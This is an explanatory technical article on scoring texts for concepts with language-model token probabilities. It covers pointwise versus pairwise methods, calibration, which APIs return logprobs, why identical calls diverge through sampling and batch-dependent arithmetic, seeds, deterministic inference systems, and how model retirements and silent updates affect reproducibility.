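A concept score is supposed to measure one quality, unlike a rating of how good a chatbot answer is overall. The study by Licht and colleagues is closer to concept scoring. Its three datasets cover fear of immigration in 334 survey answers, negativity in 935 campaign adverts, and grandstanding in 3,499 statements from hearings in the US Congress. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

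In pointwise scoring, a model rated each text from 1 to 9, and the software took the probability-weighted mean. They stopped at 9 because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, which makes its probability harder to read. In pairwise scoring, the model saw two texts and chose the one with more of the quality. Each pair went through four versions of the prompt, which swapped the order and the labels. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the choices into scores, using

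P(text i beats text j) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ)]

where z is a text's score. A text that scores 1 higher than another should win 73% of the time. The human reference scores came from the same formula, applied to comparisons by crowdworkers.

These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the human scores, then the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 1.

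| Method | Fear of immigration | Advert negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no examples | 0.71 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.14 | 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Pointwise, five examples | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.90 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Pairwise, no examples | 0.68 / 0.26 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.20 |
| Pairwise, five examples | 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.19 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that pointwise scoring is much cheaper than pairwise scoring and at least as good. It was at least as good at ordering the texts, but the pairwise scores often had smaller errors. This may be partly because the human scores came from the same kind of model as the pairwise scores and so had a similar spread.

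Adding examples to pointwise prompts usually improved the ranking of the items but could make the distances between their scores less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B on grandstanding, five examples raised the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but also raised the error from 0.16 to 0.39.

Weighting by probability improved the scores over the plain written rating in almost every test on the adverts and hearings, and in most tests on the survey answers. The scores were compared with human judgements of the concept itself, so the extra detail from weighting must be at least partly about the concept.

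The human scores are an imperfect standard. Scores from experts who rated the adverts directly had a correlation of 0.85 with the crowdworkers' scores, compared with 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Licht and colleagues also picked 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the crowdworkers ranked in opposite orders, and four annotators judged them without knowing which order was whose. The majority sided with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the crowdworkers on one, and there was no clear winner on the rest. Two of the annotators co-wrote the study, but the result is so one-sided that small differences in the table shouldn't count for much.

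Another drawback of pairwise scoring for a concept bottleneck is that a text's score depends on which other texts it is compared with. A restaurant review's score for menu variety could fall because the developer added some reviews of buffets, even though the review and the scorer stayed the same. Pairwise scoring did have a small advantage in *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o mini to score European companies' reports on their emissions targets. Each report was compared with 24 others and scored by its expected win rate. These scores separated the companies on a list of climate leaders from the rest slightly better than ratings from 1 to 5 did.

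A developer with labelled data can instead train a model to output a score directly, without reading it from tokens. Licht and colleagues did this with DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model, using 2,000 human comparisons per dataset. Its rank correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted models. But collecting thousands of comparisons for every concept brings back most of the labour that a language model was meant to save.

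### Very confident models

A weighted mean is only useful if the model spreads its probability across several ratings. If it puts 0.995 on a rating of 8 and 0.005 on 7, the mean is 7.995, so the developer gains almost nothing over using the rating of 8.

This is why weighting did so little to reduce the heaping in Llama 3.3 70B's scores for campaign adverts. On the survey answers, its written ratings and those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about equally concentrated on 6. The small model spread its probability across more ratings, so weighting smoothed out its scores. The large model put so much probability on a single rating that weighting made little difference. Chuang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o mini, whose weighted ratings mostly stayed close to whole numbers, although weighting still improved the results.

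Instruction training seems to be one cause. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how Gemma 4 31B begins its answers to school maths problems. The instruction-trained version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, while the version without that training spread its probability more widely. When the researchers forced the trained version to start with less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems. The study tested maths answers rather than concept scores, but it suggests that a probability of 0.995 may reflect instruction training more than evidence.

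### Written probabilities

A developer without access to token probabilities could ask the model to state them. Thelwall and Yang (2025) tried this in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 96,800 journal articles and asked it to estimate the percentage chance that each article deserved one, two, three or four stars for research quality.

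When the model wrote out a percentage chance for each star rating, averages based on these percentages tracked research quality much less well than ordinary written ratings did. In medicine and biology, more than half of the replies were identical: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. For the articles that got this reply, more than 90% of the scores in other calls were three stars, compared with the stated 40%. Almost every reply also gave a 10% chance to one star, a rating that the model never awarded.

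Weighting the ratings by their token probabilities worked better than either, though the improvement was small. It gave the highest correlation with quality in 24 of 34 fields, which together held 98% of the articles. The individual expert scores no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average instead. They also tested only one wording of the percentage request and one model. Still, an answer repeated for thousands of different articles can't contain much information about any of them.

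### Reasoning before the score

Many scoring prompts ask the model to explain itself before it answers, as Text Bottleneck Models do. This changes what the token probabilities mean. If r is a possible piece of reasoning, the full probability of a score is

P(score) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(score | r)

A single call produces one piece of reasoning, r, and the developer sees only the score probabilities that follow from it. For example, a restaurant review might praise the long menu but complain that half the dishes were unavailable. If the model's reasoning focuses on the length of the menu, it might give a rating of 4 a probability of 0.98. If it focuses on the missing dishes, it might give a rating of 2 the same probability. When both lines of reasoning are equally likely, the full distribution is split between 2 and 4, but each call makes the model look almost certain.

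Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. For GPT-4o's separate ratings, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 of the scale without reasoning to 0.039 with it. Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Across the four models, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy on one benchmark by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 points for the mode.

Most of that improvement came from the small models. GPT-4o's mean rose by only 0.6 points without reasoning, and its mode got worse. But small models did need the reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, on models that are now old, so their results are no reason to expect a current reasoning model to score better without its reasoning.

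Thelwall and Yang found that letting GPT-4o mini discuss the article first worked better than demanding an immediate answer when they recorded only the written rating. But an immediate answer weighted by its token probabilities worked better than either. In the study of climate reports, a short explanation made ratings from 1 to 5 worse at separating the two groups of companies, but made pairwise comparisons slightly better at it.

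Reasoning may therefore improve the model's judgement while making its uncertainty harder to see in the token probabilities. A developer who wants the benefit of reasoning and a score that reflects uncertainty can sample several complete answers, each with its own reasoning, and average the scores.

### Can the probabilities be trusted?

A yes-probability is calibrated if it matches how often yes is the right answer. For example, about 80% of reviews that score 0.8 for "mentions menu variety" should mention it. Calibration is not guaranteed. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on texts that imply exact odds, such as a 98 in 197 chance of red and a 99 in 197 chance of blue, and found that the models' probabilities did not match those odds.

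That is a good reason not to present 0.8 to a user as an 80% chance. It doesn't favour the written answer, though, which turns 0.51 into "yes". On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared the judge's preference between two answers with the average human preference. GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.145 with the mode and 0.097 with the mean. A developer with some labelled texts can also fit a correction. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the judge to reproduce the whole spread of human ratings, which requires several ratings for each text.

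Token probabilities may also favor a different answer from the one the model writes. Researchers often read them at the first token of the reply, but a model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely option at the first token with the option the model chose in its written reply. On opinion questions, the two differed up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B. On the MMLU exam questions, they differed 51% of the time for that model and 9% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B got 41.0% of the exam questions right when scored on its written answers, but only 34.9% when scored on the first token.

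Showing the expected format in the prompt made first-token answers less reliable for some models. When the prompt contained a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most likely first token was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers when the options changed order. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust when they disagreed with the first-token answers, and about equally robust when they matched.

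These are old models, and much of the trouble comes from reading probabilities at the wrong token. Thelwall and Yang had their software search each reply for the rating token. In one reply, "Score: 3*", the rating was the fourth token, after "Score", the colon and a space. The API returned log probabilities of −0.0032 for 3, −5.75 for 2 and −9.88 for 4. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005, and a probability-weighted mean score of 2.997.

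The developer should also check the total probability of the valid answers before normalizing. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.01, the normalized probability of "yes" is 0.67, even though the model was 97% likely to write something else. The developer should also add up the probabilities of different forms of the same answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", with and without a leading space.

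The decimals may also carry extra information about the label, as they can in image classifiers. For example, a model that predicts a patient is likely to die might give slightly higher yes-probabilities to questions about several conditions, even if the notes contain no more evidence for those conditions.

The clinical results are compatible with this, but the pattern isn't clear. For predicting death in hospital, the advantage of continuous features was 0.052 when the questions covered ten common diagnoses. It grew to 0.088 when McInerney and colleagues added two general questions, one of which asked whether the condition was life-threatening. The answer to that question is very close to the label, and the researchers themselves warn against questions that merely paraphrase the prediction task. On the other two tasks with both sets of questions, the advantage shrank slightly.

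The political texts are better evidence that the decimals can reflect the concept, because the weighted scores for those texts agreed more closely with human judgements of it. A developer can run the same check on a sample of reviews that all received a written "yes". If people find more menu variety described in reviews with a yes-probability of 0.95 than in those with 0.60, the decimals measure something about menus. If they don't, but the decimals still help to predict the label, rounding the scores would make the explanation more truthful.

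### Which models return logprobs?

Many developers don't have a choice, because the API returns only text. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning models have not offered logprobs since o1-preview, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*

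Some newer models can return them with reasoning switched off. In spring 2026, developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, compared their results:

| Model | What developers could get |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Five candidates for each token |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex | One candidate; a request for two or more caused a server error |
| GPT-5.4 | One candidate at first, but 20 in a later test |
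| GPT-5.4 mini | A server error when asked for 20 |

The probability of the most likely token is enough to score a yes-or-no question, as long as the model rarely writes anything other than "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.8, "no" must have nearly all of the remaining 0.2. On a five-point scale, that 0.2 could be split in any way among the other four ratings, so the weighted mean can't be calculated from the top token's probability alone.

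According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, developers can still switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are therefore the ones to try for token probabilities, though a developer should send a test request before designing a scorer around them. In October 2026 OpenAI also released a Decisions API, in which Luna answers up to 400 questions about a text or image in one request. This looks well suited to concept scoring, but the announcement mentions only typed answers, not probabilities.

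Requiring a particular output format can also make token probabilities unavailable. In January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list of logprobs when the request enforced a JSON schema. A scorer might then have to choose between a reply that software can always read and one that includes probabilities.

A working request in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows that the older GPT-4.1 nano returns 20 candidates per token. A reply in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirms that Gemini doesn't support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Open-weight models are the dependable option because developers who run them can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

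### Truncated lists

Even a list of the 20 most likely tokens may leave out part of the scale. When Licht and colleagues repeated their five-example test with GPT-4o, typically more than 90% of the texts had at least one of the nine ratings missing from the top 20. Other tokens, such as spaces and number words, can take up places on the list.

Missing ratings usually have little effect on the score, because a rating missing from the list must have a very low probability. If the ratings on the list have a total probability of 0.999, the missing ones have at most 0.001 between them, and on a scale from 1 to 9 they can move the mean by at most 0.001 × 8 = 0.008. On the campaign adverts, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.92, the same as for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose full probabilities were available.

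Truncation is a bigger problem for corrections that divide by small probabilities, such as contextual calibration. If "no" is missing from the list for a blank text, setting its probability to zero means dividing by zero, and guessing 0.001 gives a very different result from guessing 0.00001.

### Sampling the answer many times

Without access to token probabilities, a developer can estimate the distribution of scores by asking the same question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. Thelwall and Yang found that the token probabilities from one call closely matched the spread of ratings across other calls for the same article, so the two methods measure much the same thing when the answer is short. But the token probabilities sometimes changed between identical calls. One article's weighted mean was 3.08 in some calls and 3.18 in others, even though the written reply was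 the same.

Sampling needs many calls to be precise. The standard error of an average of n independent ratings is their standard deviation divided by √n. In the menu example with a mean of 3.70, the standard deviation is 1.05:

| Calls per score | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

Five calls can't reliably distinguish a mean score of 3.7 from one of 4.1, whereas one set of token probabilities gives the mean directly. Sampling also misses rare answers. A rating with a probability of 0.01 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 calls.

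Sampling several replies works with any API and any reply format. It counts the answers the model writes, so it avoids the risk of misreading the first token's probabilities. It is also the better method when the model reasons before giving a score, because each call can follow a different line of reasoning. Developers can't set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so the estimate describes that model at OpenAI's own settings.

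The price of repeated calls is no longer much of an obstacle with small models. Scoring 1,000 reviews on ten concepts, with 30 calls per concept for each review, takes 300,000 calls. At 500 tokens per prompt, that is 150 million input tokens, which cost $15 at GPT-6 Luna's standard price of $0.10 per million. Short written answers would add less than a dollar in total, but long reasoning would cost more than the prompts.

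## Why do identical calls return different scores?

If a developer sends exactly the same request about a review's menu variety twice, the two scores may differ. Some of this variation comes from random sampling, which developers can sometimes turn off. The rest comes from how servers do their arithmetic and remains even at temperature 0.

### Random sampling

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the software draws the answer at random. Two independent calls disagree if one draws "yes" and the other "no", which can happen in either order, so the probability of disagreement is

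2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The calls disagree almost half the time, even though the review, the prompt and the model are the same. With more than two options, the probability of disagreement is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of option k. For the earlier example of "high" at 0.67, "low" at 0.24 and "uncertain" at 0.09, the probability of disagreement is about 0.49.

Lowering the temperature helps, but mostly where the answer was fairly clear already. This is how often two calls disagree on a yes-or-no question:

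| Probability of "yes" at temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 48% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

### Why a temperature of 0 is not enough

At a temperature of 0, the software picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Identical calls still often return different outputs, contrary to Cohere's developer documentation page *Temperature*, which describes the output at this setting as always the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the outputs differ.

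Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1000, the second makes 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits and the differences are usually tiny, but a language model does an enormous number of these sums for each token.

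The order changes because graphics chips (GPUs) divide up the work differently depending on how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and must add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the chip splits it to use both processors, and each adds one pair. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row comes to 1010 when it is processed alone and 1000 when it is processed with three others.

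Servers run many users' requests together in batches, and batch size depends on traffic. Most servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. A request for a menu variety score can therefore get slightly different raw scores at busy and quiet times.

Thinking Machines Lab found that changing the batch size changed the result of a large matrix multiplication. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that GPU processors finish in an unpredictable order and so change the sums. The server gives repeatable results if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls what the others send.

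Scores can also change when the server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared raw next-token scores from Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a popular open-source server. In vLLM's default mode, the scores matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, but in only 3 of 14 comparisons when the server reused stored work. A concept scorer may trigger this reuse constantly, since thousands of its requests can begin with the same instructions.

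### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A tiny difference in the raw scores has no visible effect unless two tokens are almost tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, the model writes "eggs", but adding the same numbers in a slightly different order could put "butter" ahead.

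Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels (a kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU), all 1,000 answers were the same.

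Once one token changes, the rest of the answer tends to change too, because each new token depends on everything before it. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the replies. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then differed again almost immediately.

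A scorer that writes a single word has only one point where identical calls can diverge. A Text Bottleneck Model has many, because it copies out snippets and writes an explanation before it gives a score. Different text can still lead to the same score, though. Queens is in New York City, so a question about Feynman's birthplace would have the same answer in all 1,000 replies.

### Which probabilities move most

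Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities instead of the written text. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, four kinds of GPU and batches of 2 to 16 requests. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped at the first token where any runs diverged.

Variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size but was similar across the four GPUs and the four models. It was also similar in a separate test of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

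The raw scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, and the difference came from the softmax function. With two options, a small change d in the gap between their raw scores changes the probability p by roughly

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises to about 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. So the score for a review that clearly praises the menu barely changes, while scores for ambiguous concepts and mixed reviews can change the most.

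At a temperature of 0, these shifts change a written yes-or-no answer only if they move the probability of "yes" across 0.5. When the software samples at a temperature of 1, the random draw affects the answer far more than these shifts do. If the probability of "yes" is 0.60 in one call and 0.62 in the next, the calls disagree 47.6% of the time, compared with 48% if it is 0.60 in both.

Fu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU. They expect more variation when a model is split across several GPUs, as the largest models are.

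### What a seed controls

Software picks tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose the software returns "yes" whenever the next number is below the probability of "yes". If the seed produces 0.35 and the probability is 0.60, every call with that seed returns "yes".

A seed fixes the random number but not the probability of an answer. If a change of batch moves that probability from 0.60 to 0.62, the answer changes when the random number falls between those two values, which happens for 2% of seeds. Calls with independent draws disagree far more often, 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0 there is no random draw, so the seed has no effect.

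According to Hydari and Iqbal (2026) in *The Token Not Taken*, a seed makes a call repeatable only if the model, its full input, the decoding method and the numerical environment also stay fixed. A customer of a hosted service usually can't keep the numerical environment fixed. The server must also tie the random numbers to the request. If it tied them to positions in the batch instead, a request that moved up one position when another finished would get a different number.

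OpenAI described its seed setting as a "best effort" and returned a fingerprint with each reply so developers could notice changes to its systems. Microsoft warns in its documentation for the same kind of setting that some variation is common even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer replies are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be phasing the setting out. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that it is missing from the Responses API and is listed as deprecated in the Chat Completions API.

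Where a seed can be set, reusing it can hide the variation a developer is trying to measure. Thirty calls with the same seed may return the same score because they all used the same random numbers. The calls need different seeds to show how uncertain the model is.

### What identical outputs cost

Developers who run an open model themselves can remove most of the arithmetic variation, but replies take longer. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so they can't always use the fastest method. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from Qwen3 8B. The default server took 26 seconds and their first batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42.

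LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another open-source server, adopted the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. The loss was worse when only some users needed repeatable answers. With 11 requests running together, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slow kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

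Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 in the same situation. It works in three steps:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass that always has the same size, so the sums always run in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and continues from there.

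Mismatches are rare enough to make this approach practical. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 had to recompute at most 11% of the tokens.

CoRun keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the replies in a batch that it always pads to 256 places. On three large models, Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more throughput than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Every reply matched in their repeatability test, but the test was small, with 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens per reply.

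These systems suit long replies better than one-word scores. When the answer is a single word, nearly all the computation goes into processing the prompt, and CoRun processes prompts one at a time. LLM-42 also restricts how it batches prompts. It generates the first token of a reply while processing the prompt, so a one-token score would never use its checking step.

A server's deterministic mode may not work for every model. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, the raw scores matched in only 193 or 242 of the 296 comparisons between batches, depending on the attention kernel, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the server split the prompt differently. Many of these mismatches wouldn't change a written answer, because the test required every raw score to match to the last bit. Their own server, Vosti, passed all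 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it processes prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. Its guarantee applies only to a fixed combination of model, software and hardware, so moving to a new GPU could change the scores.

### How often repeated calls disagree

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question in a general knowledge exam ten times. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers were the same. The percentages below are the shares of consistent questions.

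| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | | |
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 53% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 34% |
| **Medium** | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 87% |

The standard is loose. A question still counts as consistent if one of its ten answers differs from the rest, even though 9 of the 45 possible pairs of answers (20%) then disagree.

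At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered about a fifth of the questions inconsistently. This barely affected its accuracy, because the changes in individual answers cancelled out. It averaged 64.5% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across the ten runs.

All six models are old, but current ones still differ widely in how often identical calls disagree. In the tests of option order by Ok and colleagues, two identical calls disagreed from 1.7% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol to 16.8% for the low-cost GPT-6 Luna. These are percentages of pairs of calls, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

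Sampling probably causes much more of this disagreement than arithmetic does. In the definition study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 ran at a temperature of 0, and only about one label in a hundred changed on a second platform.

Hosted models can also look more stable than they are. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because a provider might store an answer and return it when the same question is repeated, without running the model again.

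### Hidden reasoning and missing controls

Many current models write a long chain of hidden reasoning before they answer, and two calls can diverge at any token in it. If the chance of diverging were 0.1% per token, two one-token answers would differ 0.1% of the time, but two 1,000-token chains would differ 63% of the time. Chains that diverge can end in opposite scores, as in the earlier example of the long menu with missing dishes.

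Reasoning can also make scores more stable, if it leads the model clearly to one answer when several would be almost equally likely in an immediate response. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, yet its answers were far more repeatable than GPT-6 Luna's. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, but it shows that a reasoning model can give very repeatable answers.

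Developers have lost much of their control over the process. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values of these settings produce an error. Thinking is always on, and the model controls when and how much it thinks, so the amount of reasoning can vary between identical calls. Developers can set the level of effort, but they can't skip to the score by writing the start of the reply, because the API rejects that.

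OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, accepts a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error. A developer could set the temperature to 0, report this in good faith as the scoring method, and never learn that it had no effect. The usual method of setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed is now mainly an option for open models and some older or smaller hosted ones.

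### Should developers remove the variation?

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should aim for distributional reproducibility rather than deterministic inference. Under distributional reproducibility, the mix of answers stays the same from one set of calls to the next, even though single answers differ. They reason that a language model produces a probability distribution, and a single fixed answer hides most of it.

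Joshi and colleagues make a strong case against relying on one answer at a temperature of 0, but their case against batch-invariant kernels is weaker, because a server can do its arithmetic identically every time and still sample. CoRun and SGLang's deterministic mode both support this, so a developer could draw 30 answers with 30 different seeds and later reproduce each one. Batch-invariant kernels would remove only the variation due to batching, which depends partly on how busy the server is. Joshi and colleagues also separate deliberate sampling from this numerical noise, and they want reported variation to reflect the model's uncertainty.

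How much we can learn about the review from the remaining variation depends on the model. In the exam results at a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct's most common answer was wrong on 36% of the questions, and it answered most of those inconsistently (29 of the 36 percentage points). Repeating the calls would have flagged most of its errors, along with many questions it got right. Llama 3.3 70B's most common answer was wrong on 20% of the questions, but it was inconsistent on only 4 of those 20 percentage points. On the rest, it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten.

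Disagreement between calls is a useful sign that a score is doubtful, and a developer who stores only the most common answer loses that information. Agreement between calls is much weaker evidence that the score is right, especially with a larger model.

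## What happens when the model behind an API changes?

Even if two identical calls today return the same menu variety score, a call next year may not, because a different model may answer it. This can come about in four ways:

| Change | What it means | What the developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The provider withdraws the model on an announced date | Requests fail |
| Moving alias | A general model name starts to point to a newer version | Nothing, without checking the version |
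| Silent update | The provider changes the weights, system prompt or serving software without telling users | Nothing |
| Substitution | A company that hosts other firms' models sends requests to a different model | Nothing, unless the company announces it |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the request. The weights may change through further training or through quantization, which stores them less precisely so that the model costs less to run.

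### What a pinned snapshot promises

The main protection against moving aliases and silent updates is a pinned snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-4* describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and gives any new version a new ID. It may still change the software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

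A snapshot fixes the weights, but a minor difference in the serving software could still change the score when two possible scores are nearly tied.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. The difference can matter a good deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

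The settings an API accepts can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k. A scorer that sets the temperature to 0 on an older Claude model therefore has to keep using an earlier API version.

### Which scorers can developers still call?

GPT-4-0613, the scorer in the original Text Bottleneck Models, is almost certainly no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0613 and its alias, gpt-4. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed it from the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but most people can no longer repeat the scoring that Ludan and colleagues did. GPT-4.1 nano,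 the model in the working logprob request described earlier, had the same shutdown date.

CHiLL is much less vulnerable to such changes because its scorer, Flan-T5-XXL, is an open model that anyone can download, and no provider can withdraw the copies people already have.

Notice periods are short compared with the length of a research project. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Butler and colleagues used, was still active in early December, but Anthropic had committed to keeping it only until 15 October, so it could retire the model at any time with two months' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini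 and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Many of the results in the earlier sections come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Retiring a model at least produces an error message. But the error can go unnoticed if the scorer catches it and stores a 0, as a Text Bottleneck Model does with a reply it can't parse.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of change between versions. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as mathematics, programming and opinion surveys. OpenAI presented these as different versions, so the study shows what a developer might see when an alias switches to a new snapshot, but it is not evidence that OpenAI altered a pinned snapshot.

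In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that because all 500 numbers were prime, a model could get every question right by always answering yes. It also reported a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of ability.

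In the revised version of Chen and colleagues' study, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March version does better here than in the essay's test, probably because the essay's composites had no factors below 30, while the revised study included even numbers and other easy cases. In both tests, the June version answered "composite" almost regardless of the number. A concept scorer could go wrong in the same way, by switching its default answer from yes to no.

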